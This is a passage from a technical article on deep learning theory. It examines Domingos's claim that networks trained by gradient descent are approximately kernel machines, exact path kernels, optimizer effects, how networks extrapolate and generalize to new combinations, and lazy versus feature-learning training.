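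Such a series is much more flexible than one kernel machine. With 1,000 training examples and 10,000 steps, it has ten million coefficients instead of a thousand, and 10,000 kernels instead of one. Domingos compares gradient descent to boosting, and this comparison describes the formula better than his paper's title does. Boosting adds up many weak predictors, each chosen to reduce the errors left by the sum so far. In his comparison, the weak predictors are kernel machines built on the tangent kernel.

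The reply also works only if the loss has no regularization term. Practitioners often add a penalty on large parameters, such as ½c‖θ‖². Domingos shows that such a penalty adds a term to b(x), which for this example is −c∫ ∇f(x) · θ dt. The formula then multiplies the query's gradient by the parameters, including what remains of their random starting values, as well as by the gradients of training examples.

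### What follows about weights, brittleness and representations

Domingos describes the weights of a trained network as a superposition of its training examples. Under gradient flow the parameters move with velocity −Σ ℓᵢ′(t)∇f(xᵢ), and adding this up over training gives

θ_T = θ₀ − Σ ∫ ℓᵢ′(t) ∇f(xᵢ) dt

so the parameters are their starting values plus a weighted sum of the examples' gradients. This explains how a network can compare a query with all its training examples without storing any of them. An ordinary kernel machine with a million examples has a table of a million million similarities, whereas the network adds everything into one list of parameters.

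The superposition is real, but its terms depend on one another. Each gradient ∇f(xᵢ) is taken at the parameters at that point in training, which also depend on the other examples. Removing one photograph from the training set would therefore change the gradients of the rest, which complicates tracing an output to particular examples.

Domingos also thinks the formula explains why networks can fail quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training example, since kernel methods do this in high-dimensional spaces. Kernels that fall off with distance, such as the Gaussian, do behave this way, but the dot product of a linear model grows as the query vector gets longer. The tangent kernel need not track the distance between inputs. In Domingos's example, the peaks of a sine wave are all close together in gradient space, however far apart they are as inputs.

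Bell and colleagues measured the kernel of a small network trained to separate three clusters of points. In most directions, kernel values rose and estimated uncertainty fell with distance from the training data, so the danger was that the network would give confident answers far from it. The brittleness Domingos expected would instead leave distant queries with little similarity to any training point.

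Most ambitiously, Domingos doubts the usual view that a deep network learns to describe its inputs by useful features, such as a unit that responds to smiles. He argues that the features in his formula are the gradients of a function fixed in advance, and that gradient descent only selects among them.

The function is fixed in advance only as a function of inputs and parameters together. Its gradient at a given photograph depends on the parameters, and training sets those. Courtois and colleagues give an identity that makes this plain, although they use it for another purpose. Most networks end in a linear layer, f(x) = W · P(x) + c, where P(x) lists the activities of the last hidden layer. The gradient of the output with respect to W is P(x), and with respect to c it is 1. The tangent kernel is therefore

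K(x, x′) = P(x) · P(x′) + 1 + (terms from the lower layers)

If training has produced a unit in the last hidden layer that responds to smiles, that unit's activity is one of the features in the kernel. The trained network is an exact linear function of its final gradients. The weights in this function are W and c on the last layer's entries and zero on all the others.

Courtois and colleagues tested this on points in the plane, where one class lay on a circle and the other inside it. A linear classifier failed on the points' coordinates but reached 100% accuracy on the network's gradients. Since the network itself classified every training point correctly, the identity guarantees that a perfect linear classifier on the gradients exists.

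So the path kernel can be calculated only after training, and it already reflects whatever the network has learned, so the formula can't show that nothing was learned. Domingos can still say that gradient descent selects features from a space set by the architecture, but that space contains the gradients at every setting of the parameters, and other researchers call selecting from it learning a representation. Guo, He and Morel (2026) adopt his reading in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, though in their experiments the tangent kernel came to group inputs by class during training.

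### Finite steps

Domingos assumes that the steps of training are small enough for a smooth curve to approximate them. Courtois and colleagues replace the assumption with an error term. They expand the output to first order around each step and add up the results. With the average loss over n examples and a learning rate η_k at step k, this gives

f_final(x) = f₀(x) − (1/n) Σ_k Σ_i η_k ℓᵢ′(k) K_k(x, xᵢ) + error

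where the error is at most of order Σ η_k². For a fixed total amount of training, halving every step and taking twice as many halves this bound. It can still be large. Their experiment on the circle used 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so the sum of the squared rates was 1, and the bound alone does not guarantee an accurate formula. For a linear model there is no error at any step size.

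The path-kernel formula also covers networks with several outputs. The similarity of two inputs is then a table of numbers, 10 by 10 for a network with ten outputs, because correcting one output on a training example can change every output on the query.

They conclude from this, and from experiments in which networks filled in shapes, that a network learns only by similarity and that nothing guarantees it will extrapolate. The formula doesn't guarantee extrapolation, but it doesn't rule it out either, and some of their smaller networks did learn an exact rule.

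### The exact path kernel

Bell and colleagues remove the error term altogether. During one step the parameters move in a straight line from θ_s to θ_{s+1}. The change in the output on x equals the average of ∇f(x) along this line, multiplied by the movement of the parameters. That is the fundamental theorem of calculus and involves no approximation. The movement itself is −ηΣ ℓᵢ′(s)∇f(xᵢ), with the training gradients taken at θ_s, the start of the step. So the change in the output is exactly

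f_{s+1}(x) − f_s(x) = −η Σ ℓᵢ′(s) [average of ∇f(x) along the step] · ∇f(xᵢ)

The product on the right uses the query's gradient averaged over the step and the training example's gradient at the start of the step. Swapping the two inputs would change the product's value, so it is not yet a kernel.

To restore the symmetry, Bell and colleagues tag every input as a training example or a query. Their feature map uses the gradient at the start of the step for training examples and the gradient at each point along the step for queries. Multiplying these features and averaging over the step produces a symmetric, positive semi-definite function. A training photograph and an identical copy submitted as a query therefore have different features, though the difference shrinks with the step size.

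The finished network is then exactly a sum of kernel machines, one for each step:

f_final(x) = b + Σ_s Σ_i a_{i,s} K_s(x, xᵢ), with a_{i,s} = −ηℓᵢ′(s)

If the slope ℓᵢ′ is the same at every step, each example's coefficient is constant, so the kernels from all the steps can be added together. The sum is then a single kernel machine whose coefficients do not depend on the query. This doesn't work with squared error, because the slope changes as the output approaches its target.

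It does work for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, if log-softmax is counted as part of the network. Log-softmax turns a classifier's scores for the classes into log-probabilities, and cross-entropy is minus the log-probability of the correct class. Bell and colleagues treat log-softmax as the network's last layer. The slope of the loss with respect to the network's outputs is then −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, at every step and for every example. If log-softmax were part of the loss instead, the slope would depend on the current probabilities and would change during training.

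The shrinking errors are now part of the kernel. With two classes and a single score z, the gradient of the correct class's log-probability is (1 − p)∇z up to sign, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. A training example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no similarity to any input, whatever it depicts. Bell and colleagues observed something like this in their three-cluster network, where examples near the boundaries between classes had somewhat larger kernel values than others of their class.

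The theorem also requires the starting output to be the same for every input, because otherwise b depends on the query. Setting the last layer's weights to zero before training achieves this. For ten classes, every output then starts at log(1/10).

In the three-cluster test, the kernel machine reproduced the network's outputs to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The team then tested a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They saved its parameters at every training step, recomputed the gradient of every training example at those parameters, and averaged the query's gradient over points along each step. The kernel machine matched the network accurately when they used 200 points per step, but not when they used only one, as earlier versions of the formula did.

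Such classifiers are therefore exactly kernel machines, a stronger result than the "approximately" in the title of Domingos's paper. But one has to train the network first to find its kernel, and that kernel is not unique. Bell and colleagues note that following a different route between the same two parameter settings, such as changing one parameter at a time, gives another kernel machine with identical outputs. Two kernel machines that exactly describe the same network can therefore assign the odd face the same label but different similarities to a given training photograph.

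### How the optimizer changes the similarity

Most networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, or with a method derived from it. Domingos handles batches by summing only over the examples in the current batch at each step. In their paper on interpolation formulas, Guo and colleagues instead approximate the random steps by a continuous random process whose averages match those of SGD up to an error of order η. Their formulas therefore describe the expected output over the random choices of batches, and the output of a single training run can differ from it.

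| Optimizer | Each step | Change to the formula | Order of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Uses a random batch | Averages the tangent kernel over random training paths | η |
| SGD with momentum | Adds earlier gradients, with fading weight | Compares the query's gradient now with training gradients from earlier times | η |
| RMSprop | Divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size | Divides each parameter's contribution to the similarity in the same way | η |
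| Adam | Combines momentum and rescaling | Makes both changes | √η |

With a common momentum setting of 0.9, a gradient from ten steps earlier still has about 35% of its original weight. Under the weaker result for Adam, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 reduces the error bound by only a factor of 10.

Rescaling can change how a network extends a concept. Suppose a linear predictor starts at zero and trains on the previous section's encoding with the larger word, where the training photographs are (2, 1) and (−2, −1) and the odd face is (2, −1). Gradient descent keeps the weights proportional to (2, 1) and ends at (0.4, 0.2), so the output for the odd face is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60. RMSprop divides out the difference in gradient size, so both weights grow equally and end at about (⅓, ⅓), which gives an output of ⅔ − ⅓ ≈ 0.33. Both predictors fit the training photographs and call the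 odd face "happy", but the margin with RMSprop is just over half the margin with gradient descent.

These formulas require smooth networks. With ReLU units, they apply only while no unit switches between active and inactive on a given input, and units may switch many times during training. Guo and colleagues leave that case for later work.

### Second-order corrections

In *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, Guo and colleagues work out the terms of order η, leaving an error of order η². One comes from the finite size of the steps. Gradient descent does not quite follow gradient flow, because the slope changes during a step. For the loss ½λθ² with ηλ = 0.1, one step multiplies θ by 0.900, whereas gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by 0.905. A corrected flow, with velocity

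dθ/dt = −∇L − (η/2)H∇L

gives 0.900 again. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves.

In the formula for the output, the correction appears as a second comparison between the query and each training example, ∇f(x)ᵀH∇f(xᵢ), multiplied by η/2. Directions in which the loss curves more sharply get more weight. The paper calls this symmetric function a kernel. But the loss of a neural network can curve downwards in some directions, so the function may not be positive semi-definite, in which case it is not a kernel in the strict sense.

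Random batches add a different kind of term. They make the parameters jitter, which shifts the average output when the output is a curved function of the parameters. For example, if the output is θ² and θ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, the average output is 1.01 instead of 1. The shift depends on the second derivatives of the output on x with respect to the parameters, combined with the spread of the batch gradients. Doubling the size of a small batch roughly halves the shift, and using the whole training set for every batch removes it. The version for momentum has a similar term that gives less weight to older jitter.

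This term weakens Domingos's reply, because the query enters it through the second derivatives of the network's output on the query, not through a dot product of the query's gradient with a training example's. For a single training run, the reply still holds in the exact formula of Bell and colleagues, because averaging the query's gradient along a step already accounts for those second derivatives. But the comparison must use this averaged gradient rather than the gradient at one setting of the parameters.

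### The null-space theorem

Guo and colleagues' paper on interpolation formulas also contains a theorem about the error left when training stops. Let f* be the correct function and Δ(x) = f*(x) − f_T(x) be this error. Averaging K_T(x, x′)Δ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives the direction in which further training would move the output on x. The null space of the kernel consists of the error patterns for which this average is zero at every x. By the theorem, with squared error and a learning rate approaching zero, Δ lies close to the null space with probability approaching 1.

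Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate proportional to the average of Δ(x)K_T(x, x′)Δ(x′) over all pairs of inputs. The theorem assumes that the loss has stopped falling, so this average must be about zero. For a positive semi-definite kernel, this means that the remaining error is close to the null space, where the kernel cannot correct it, provided that the kernel's nonzero eigenvalues are not too small. The paper does not state this last condition, but it is needed because even a large error along a direction with a tiny eigenvalue barely affects the average.

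Guo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of six ReLU units learning the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each unit activates when its input exceeds a threshold. When all six thresholds started at 1, the error on new inputs fell steadily. When one started at 2, no training input activated that unit, so its parameters had zero gradient and never changed. The unit did activate for inputs above 2, where it added an untrained contribution to the output, and the error stayed higher. In Domingos's formula, this contribution is part of b(x) that training left in place.

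The theorem is seriously limited as an account of generalization because its proof averages the loss over the entire distribution of inputs, as if the network had unlimited training data. With a finite training set, the same argument shows only that the vector of training errors lies in the null space of the table of similarities between training examples. If that table is invertible, the training errors are zero, but the argument implies nothing about the errors on other inputs.

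Even with unlimited data, the theorem would not determine how the network labels an unsmiling face marked HAPPY. In the labelled photographs the word always matches the expression, so a distribution that follows this pattern gives such faces a probability of zero. Errors on them add nothing to the average in the theorem, so the theorem holds whether the network calls the face happy or sad.

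## What a fixed similarity implies for inputs unlike the training data

A kernel machine gives an answer for every input, even an unsmiling face marked HAPPY, a photograph ten times too bright or a symbol that no training example contains. It computes the answer with the formula k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, which the kernel and the labelled examples determine. Several theorems describe the answers to such inputs, but most of them assume a fixed kernel, so they apply to ordinary networks only to the extent that the tangent kernel stays constant during training.

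### How the error changes when the inputs change

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive a formula for the average error of kernel regression when new inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. It uses the kernel's eigenfunctions, which extend the eigenvectors of the similarity table from a finite list of examples to the whole training distribution. If the correct function contains an eigenfunction with eigenvalue η and coefficient c, then the kernel machine trained on P examples contains it, on average, with coefficient

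c × Pη/(Pη + κ)

The positive number κ depends on the kernel, P and any penalty for large weights. With P = 100 and κ = 1, the machine recovers 91% of a component whose eigenvalue is 0.1, but 9% of one whose eigenvalue is 0.001.

These shortfalls depend only on the training distribution, but how much they affect the error depends on the new distribution. The error rises if the new inputs lie where the poorly learned eigenfunctions are large, and falls if they lie where those functions are close to zero. Canatar and colleagues produced both effects with 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s by searching for test distributions that raised or lowered the predicted error. Trained networks with layers of 2,000 units matched the predictions closely. The derivation covers only fixed kernels and uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

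Like the null-space theorem, this formula can't determine the network's output on the odd face, which has probability zero under the training distribution. Predicting the output on such inputs requires theorems about how a particular kernel extends a function.

### Straight lines away from the data

One way for an input to be strange is to be very large. Take the two-layer ReLU network without biases from the section on very wide networks. For each random list of weights w, its kernel has the features x and w · x if w · x is positive, and zeros otherwise. Multiplying x by a positive number c does not change the sign of w · x, so the same units stay active and every feature grows by the factor c. Hence K(cx, x′) = cK(x, x′), and

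f(cx) = Σ aᵢK(cx, xᵢ) = c f(x)

The output is proportional to the distance from the origin along any ray, so it grows without limit while the verdict stays the same. If an odd face has an output of 0.60, multiplying every entry of its encoding by ten raises the output to 6.0. This holds even if the kernel isn't fixed, because any ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c f(x) for any positive c, whatever its parameters.

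Suppose we train such a network to square numbers using two examples, 1 → 1 and −1 → 1. It has to learn the absolute value |x| instead, so at x = 3 it outputs 3 rather than 9.

Biases let the network's output bend near the data, but their influence fades with distance. A bias acts like an extra input entry that always equals 1, so the input at distance t in direction v becomes (tv, 1). This points the same way as (v, 1/t), which approaches (v, 0), the case without biases, as t grows. The angle between (v, 1/t) and (v, 0) is arctan(1/t). Dividing it by π gives the share of random units whose on-or-off state still differs from the limit, which is about 3% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. The output is linear once the units stop switching.

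Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks in the fixed-kernel regime, trained with squared loss. Along each direction, the slope of the output approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data, coming within ε of it at a distance of order 1/ε. Any ReLU network eventually becomes linear because it consists of finitely many linear pieces, but the theorem also gives the rate. In experiments with networks of various depths, widths and learning rates, the outputs became linear almost immediately outside the training range, and a straight line accounted for more than 99% of their variation.

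Networks of this kind therefore can't extrapolate a quadratic, a cosine or a square root. They can extrapolate a linear function, but only if the training data cover enough directions. In one dimension, a network without biases trained on f(x) = x with only the example 1 → 1 gives 0 at −1 instead of −1, because no unit is active on both inputs. Adding the example −1 → −1 fixes this. For inputs with d entries, Xu and colleagues prove that 2d examples are enough if they are d perpendicular inputs and their opposites. They also prove that the network converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows, if the training distribution reaches every direction.

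In their experiments, errors were much larger when one entry was constant during training or when some entries had only one sign. They connect this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts, the data lack the directions in which the animal and the background vary separately.

### Building in the right nonlinearity

A nonlinear task may consist of linear steps joined by a known nonlinear operation. For example, an algorithm can find the shortest distance from a starting point to a junction in a road network by adding each neighbouring junction's shortest distance to the length of the connecting road, which is linear, and then taking the minimum of these sums, which is nonlinear.

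Graph neural networks update each junction by applying a small trained network to its neighbours and combining the results. If the combining step takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition, which it can extend to longer roads and larger maps. If it takes a sum, which is more common, the trained part has to approximate the minimum, which it does only within the training range. Xu and colleagues found that the version with the minimum extrapolated far better.

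They prove such a result for a simpler task, finding the largest number of connections that any node in a graph has. In the fixed-kernel regime, a one-layer network that takes a maximum at the end learns this task exactly if the training graphs are varied enough, while a network that uses sums fails to extrapolate. For harder tasks, the idea is still a hypothesis, though experiments support it.

The designer can also put the nonlinearity into the inputs. To predict the motion of bodies under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network, for each pair of bodies, the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. This added no information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but it left only linear steps to learn. Extrapolation to new masses and distances improved. In both cases, supplying the nonlinearity made less difference within the training range,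 so a good score on familiar inputs wouldn't have shown that it was missing.

### New combinations of familiar parts

The odd face is a new combination of a familiar word and a familiar expression, and is not far from the training photographs. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) determines what kernel machines can do with such combinations, assuming that the similarity of two inputs depends only on which attributes match. The kernel of a very wide, fully connected network has this property if the inputs are one-hot encoded, meaning that each possible value of an attribute has its own entry, equal to 1 when the value is present and 0 otherwise.

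With two attributes, let κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ be the similarities of inputs that share none, one or both of them. The kernel splits into

K = κ₀ + δ₁[first matches] + δ₁[second matches] + δ₂[both match]

where each bracket is 1 or 0, δ₁ = κ₁ − κ₀ and δ₂ = κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀. In the sum of aᵢK(x, xᵢ) over the training examples, the first term contributes a constant, the second a number that depends only on the first attribute, and the third a number that depends only on the second. The last term contributes only if the same combination occurred in training. For a new combination, therefore,

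f(x) = constant + f₁(first attribute) + f₂(second attribute)

With more attributes, the sum also includes a term for every partial combination, or conjunction, that occurred in training. The machine can fit any training labels by using the full conjunctions, but on new combinations it can only add up values for the parts and conjunctions it was trained on. The theorem applies only to fixed kernels.

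### OR or XOR

Two yes-or-no attributes give four possible inputs, written 00, 01, 10 and 11. The training examples are 00, 01 and 10, with labels 0, 1 and 1. Both OR, which requires at least one attribute, and XOR, which requires exactly one, fit these examples. They differ only on 11, where OR gives 1 and XOR gives 0.

Let identical cases have similarity 1, cases that share one attribute similarity s, and cases that share none similarity 0. The table K has rows (1, s, s), (s, 1, 0) and (s, 0, 1), and solving Ka = y gives

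a = (−2s, 1, 1) / (1 − 2s²)

The case 11 has similarity 0 to 00 and s to each of the others, so

f(11) = 2s / (1 − 2s²)

At s = 0.5 the weights are (−2, 2, 2) and the output is 2. At s = 0.2 they are about (−0.43, 1.09, 1.09) and the output is 0.43. Both kernels fit the training labels perfectly, but with a threshold of one half, the first agrees with OR and the second with XOR, and the classification changes at s ≈ 0.225.

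At s = 0.5 the term for conjunctions, δ₂ = 1 − 2s, is zero, so the machine only counts attributes. A smaller s shifts weight to the conjunctions, which don't help with a case outside the training set, and the output at 11 shrinks towards 0.

The two-layer ReLU kernel from the section on very wide networks can give either answer, depending on how the attributes are encoded. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with labels −1, 1 and 1, for which the threshold is 0.

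| Kernel | One attribute shared | None shared | f(11), labels 0, 1, 1 | f(11), labels −1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 (yes) | 3.00 (yes) |
| s = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.43 (no) | 0.52 (yes) |
| Two-layer ReLU, one-hot encoding | 0.47 | 0.16 | 1.11 (yes) | 1.47 (yes) |
| Two-layer ReLU, attributes as ±1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.34 (no) | 0.39 (yes) |

With labels of −1 and 1, all four kernels agree with OR, so the agreement with XOR in the second and fourth rows depends on how the labels are written. The output at 11 in those rows is small because the case only weakly resembles the training examples, not because the machines have learned an interaction between the attributes. Under the first labeling, a small output means "no".

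A further label can settle which attribute matters. Suppose someone adds the unsmiling face marked HAPPY to the training photographs with the label "sad", or −1. The missing combination is now a smiling face marked SAD. If word and expression count equally, its output is

2s² / (1 − 2s²)

which is positive for every s above 0, so the verdict is "happy", as it should be. Lippl and Stachenfeld derive this formula for a task of the same form. The output is a full 1 at s = 0.5 but only 0.09 at s = 0.2. They explain the weakness by a shortcut: going by the word still gets two of the three training photographs right, and the machine can memorize the third.

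### What the sums can and cannot express

Memorization also distorts purely additive tasks. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, symbols stand for the values −4 to 4, the label is the sum of two values, and every training pair includes the symbol for 0. At s = 0.4, with similarities scaled as in the OR example, the machine returns two thirds of the correct sum on new pairs, so for 3 + 4 it gives 4.67. If training covers every pair that includes one of three symbols whose values average 0, the fraction rises to 86%. Depth makes the distortion worse, because in a random ReLU network s tends to 0 as layers are added and the kernel turns into a look-up table.

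The model cannot extend some relations to new pairs. Suppose the task is to decide whether two items belong to the same class, where A and C are in one class and D and F are in another. None of the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC occurs in training, although other pairs imply the answers. The outputs for AC and DF should be high and those for AF and DC low. But each output is a constant plus f₁ of the first item plus f₂ of the second, so the outputs for AC and DF have the same sum as those for AF and DC, and no choice of f₁ and f₂ can get all four right. The model can extend a ranking, where the task is to decide which of two items stands higher in an order, because f₁ can be the first item's rank and f₂ the negative of the second item's rank.

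With three attributes, the machine can express some rules that depend on context. In one task, a context attribute determines which of two other attributes decides the label. The training data include each context with each value, so the necessary conjunctions are available, but whether the machine uses them depends on the kernel. In the hardest version, context alone predicts two thirds of the training labels, and kernels that weighted single attributes heavily relied on context and got every new case wrong.

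Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar behaviour in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on combinations of images. Sums over familiar parts and conjunctions predicted the networks' outputs on new combinations well. When the task was to add values, the outputs were too small, and accuracy on the hardest context task was below chance. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these networks. In the convolutional networks, for instance, the tangent kernel changed substantially during training. A network can also overcome the limit by learning new features. ReLU networks that started from very small weights did this and solved the same-class task on new pairs, while networks in the fixed-kernel regime failed.

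### The preference for low-degree functions

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) study what networks do when a whole region of the input space is missing from training. They write each yes-or-no attribute as +1 or −1. Every function of such attributes is a weighted sum of products of attributes, and a product's degree is the number of attributes in it.

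If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, for both attributes and labels, XOR is the product x₀x₁, which has degree 2. If the case (−1, −1) never occurs in training, the degree-1 function x₀ + x₁ − 1 fits the training data just as well. At the missing case, this function gives −3, while XOR gives +1. Converted back to 0/1 labels, −3 becomes 2, which is what the kernel with s = 0.5 predicts.

Abbe and colleagues define the min-degree interpolator as the function that fits the training data with the least weight on products of the highest degree, then the least on the next highest, and so on. They prove that a very wide network with random hidden units learns approximately this function when only the output weights train, which keeps the kernel fixed. The theorem assumes that the correct function depends on a limited number of attributes while the total number d grows, and that the activation function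 can express products of every degree needed.

The reason is that products of more attributes need larger output weights. In the random units, a product of k attributes out of d has a squared strength of order d⁻ᵏ, so reproducing it takes squared output weights of order dᵏ. With 100 attributes, a product of two needs squared weights roughly 100 times as large as a single attribute does. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, so it replaces products of many attributes with products of fewer, or with single attributes, wherever the training data allow it.

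This also explains why the OR/XOR verdict was so sensitive to s. Every function that fits the three training cases has the form

(1 − α)(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + αx₀x₁

where Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage. In labels of 0 and 1, its value at the missing case is 2 − 2α, so the verdict flips at α = 0.75. The kernel with s = 0.2 has a leakage of 0.78. Such a large value is possible because the example has only two attributes. In their experiments with random hidden units, the leakage fell as they added irrelevant attributes.

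The preference can produce plainly wrong answers. Suppose a network learns majority voting among three voters from data in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote no. The min-degree interpolator is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

which is correct on all the training data. But if voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it gives +1, so the motion passes by one vote to two.

Unlike most of the theorems here, two in this paper concern networks whose kernel changes during training. Abbe and colleagues consider linear networks trained in all their layers on data in which one attribute always equals +1, so a constant could replace that attribute. They prove that the attribute's learned coefficient goes to zero as the starting parameters are made smaller. The proofs cover two-layer fully connected networks, under a condition on the starting weights, and networks of any depth that process each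 attribute separately. So a network of this kind ignores an attribute that never varied in training, even if the concept depends on it.

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves a corresponding lemma for min-degree interpolators in general. If only the first N attributes vary in training, the interpolator depends only on those attributes. The proof sets the remaining attributes to 1 in any function that fits the training data, which leaves the fit unchanged and lowers the degree. A learner that chooses the min-degree interpolator therefore can't extend a rule to longer inputs if the rule depends on the added positions.

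The evidence for transformers is experimental. A transformer processes a sequence of symbols using attention, which lets each position draw on information from other positions. With 15 attributes, the transformers that Abbe and colleagues trained came very close to the min-degree interpolator. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers showed a weaker preference, and large learning rates could weaken it further. In transformers that could attend only to earlier positions and had no separate information about position, the preference depended on where the relevant attributes were placed. The leakage was about 0.5 in two of the eight placements and 0.15 or less in the others.

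### Relations between symbols absent from training

In the last case, the new inputs share no parts with the training data. A network is trained to tell whether two letters are the same, with AA and BB labelled +1 and AB and BA labelled −1. The new pairs are CC and CD.

A fully connected network cannot tell CC from CD in the fixed-kernel regime. With one-hot encoding, its kernel depends only on the number of positions in which two strings match. Neither CC nor CD matches any training pair in any position, so each training example is equally similar to both, and the network gives them the same output. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves that fully connected networks trained by SGD or Adam also fail outside this regime, on any amount of data. The proof uses a symmetry of the network. The network's starting weights for C in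 the first position and C in the second are unrelated random numbers, and no training example links them.

Even before training, a transformer's kernel depends on which positions within each string hold the same symbol, because attention compares a string's positions with one another. AA shares no letters with BB or BC, but AA and BB each repeat a symbol, so their similarity can differ from that of AA and BC. The kernel therefore doesn't meet Lippl and Stachenfeld's assumption, and their limit doesn't apply.

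Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that this is enough for a large family of tasks. Each task consists of templates, such as "αα" and "αβ", in which any symbols can replace the Greek letters, and the label depends only on the template. If the training examples use many different symbols, most pairs of examples share none, and their similarity depends only on their templates. The similarity table is then approximately made up of blocks, one for each pair of templates. If a small table containing one typical value from each block is invertible, a new string has almost the same similarities to the training data as other strings from its template, and kernel regression gives it approximately their average label.

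For a fully connected network on the same-or-different task, all four entries of the small table are equal, so it is not invertible. For the transformer kernel, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that it is invertible for almost every setting of the network's constants. With n examples, the error on unseen symbols is then at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability of at least about 1 − δ, where C does not depend on n. The diversity ρ is the reciprocal of the highest probability with which any one symbol appears in a template's open places. If a template has one open place and 100 equally likely symbols, ρ is 100 and the second term is C/10. With 10,000 symbols it is C/100. More examples with the same few symbols reduce only the first term.

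The theorem applies to the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide transformer with one layer of attention and a cosine activation function, in which only the last layer trains. Transformers trained in full also learned to handle unseen symbols as the training set grew, but they needed a great many examples for such simple tasks. A remedy based on the proof was to add one trainable number to each attention unit to strengthen the comparison of identical symbols. This cut the data needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks.

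Recognizing a relation is easier than producing a new symbol. A network trained to copy single letters, with the examples A → A and B → B, should answer C with C. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, for a network with only an attention layer, the error on an unseen letter does not begin to fall at the start of training when the letters are represented by very long lists of numbers. Long random lists are nearly perpendicular, so a training step that improves the copying of A has almost no effect on C. Adding a second trainable number to each attention unit, which passes a symbol's representation straight through, solves this problem because every training letter then adjusts a parameter that is also used to copy the unseen one.

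## What is proved about networks that learn features

Whether training changes the tangent kernel depends largely on scale, meaning how large the network's output and starting weights are compared with the change needed to fit the labels. The same architecture can act as a fixed kernel machine at one scale and learn its own similarity measure at another.

### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, 2018) show that a network can have a nearly constant tangent kernel without being wide. They call training lazy when the loss falls a lot while the gradients of the output hardly change. In the opposite regime, called feature-learning or rich, the hidden units' responses change substantially and the tangent kernel changes with them.

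A rough calculation gives their criterion. Let D be the distance from the starting outputs to the labels, S the slope of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and C their curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. To cover the distance D, the parameters must move by about D/S. This changes the slope by about CD/S, which as a fraction of the slope itself is

κ = CD/S²

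If κ is much smaller than 1, the network reaches its labels before its gradients have had time to change, and training is lazy.

If the output starts at zero, multiplying it by a constant α leaves D unchanged. The slope and curvature both grow by a factor of α, so κ shrinks by the same factor. Chizat and colleagues prove that over any fixed training time, with the loss rescaled to keep the speed comparable, the parameters move a distance of order 1/α and the outputs stay within order 1/α of the linearized network's. The proof works for almost any smooth model.

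Larger starting weights have a similar effect. In a ReLU network with five layers of weights and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2⁵ = 32, so the doubling acts like α = 32 if the starting output is kept near zero. The effect of width depends on the factor in front of the sum over hidden units. With the factor 1/√m of the NTK scaling, κ falls like 1/√m and a wide network has to become lazy, but with the factor 1/m it doesn't have to.

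Chizat and colleagues also compared the two regimes on CIFAR-10 image classification. A widened VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, classified 89.7% of test images correctly with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. This comparison overstates the value of learned features, because the lazy networks also failed to fit their training data, reaching only 61% and 55% accuracy on it. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to badly conditioned linearized models, whose errors shrink extremely slowly in some directions. Arora and colleagues' purpose-built convolutional kernel, which reached 77% test accuracy, avoided that problem.

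### A network small enough to solve

The first section's two-layer linear network can be solved completely. Write it as

f(x) = a(w · x)

where x has two coordinates. Suppose the inputs are whitened, which means that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, and let the correct answer be the first coordinate, x₁. Start w at zero and a at some positive number A.

With e = (1, 0), half the average squared error is ½|aw − e|², and gradient flow gives

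dw/dt = a(e − aw)

da/dt = w · (e − aw)

Since w starts at zero, it only ever moves along the first axis. Both |w|² and a² grow at the rate 2aw · (e − aw), so their difference never changes:

a² − |w|² = A²

Training ends when aw = e, so |w| = 1/a. Substituting this into the conserved quantity gives a² = (A² + √(A⁴ + 4))/2.

In matrix form, the tangent kernel from the first section is K(x, x′) = xᵀ(a²I + wwᵀ)x′. Take the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), which agree only on the coordinate that matters. Before training, their similarity is zero. After training, it is w₁²/(2a² + w₁²), where w₁ is the first entry of w and the kernel is normalized so that each input has similarity 1 to itself.

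| Starting value A | κ = 1/A² | Final a² | Final w₁² | Similarity after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.16 |
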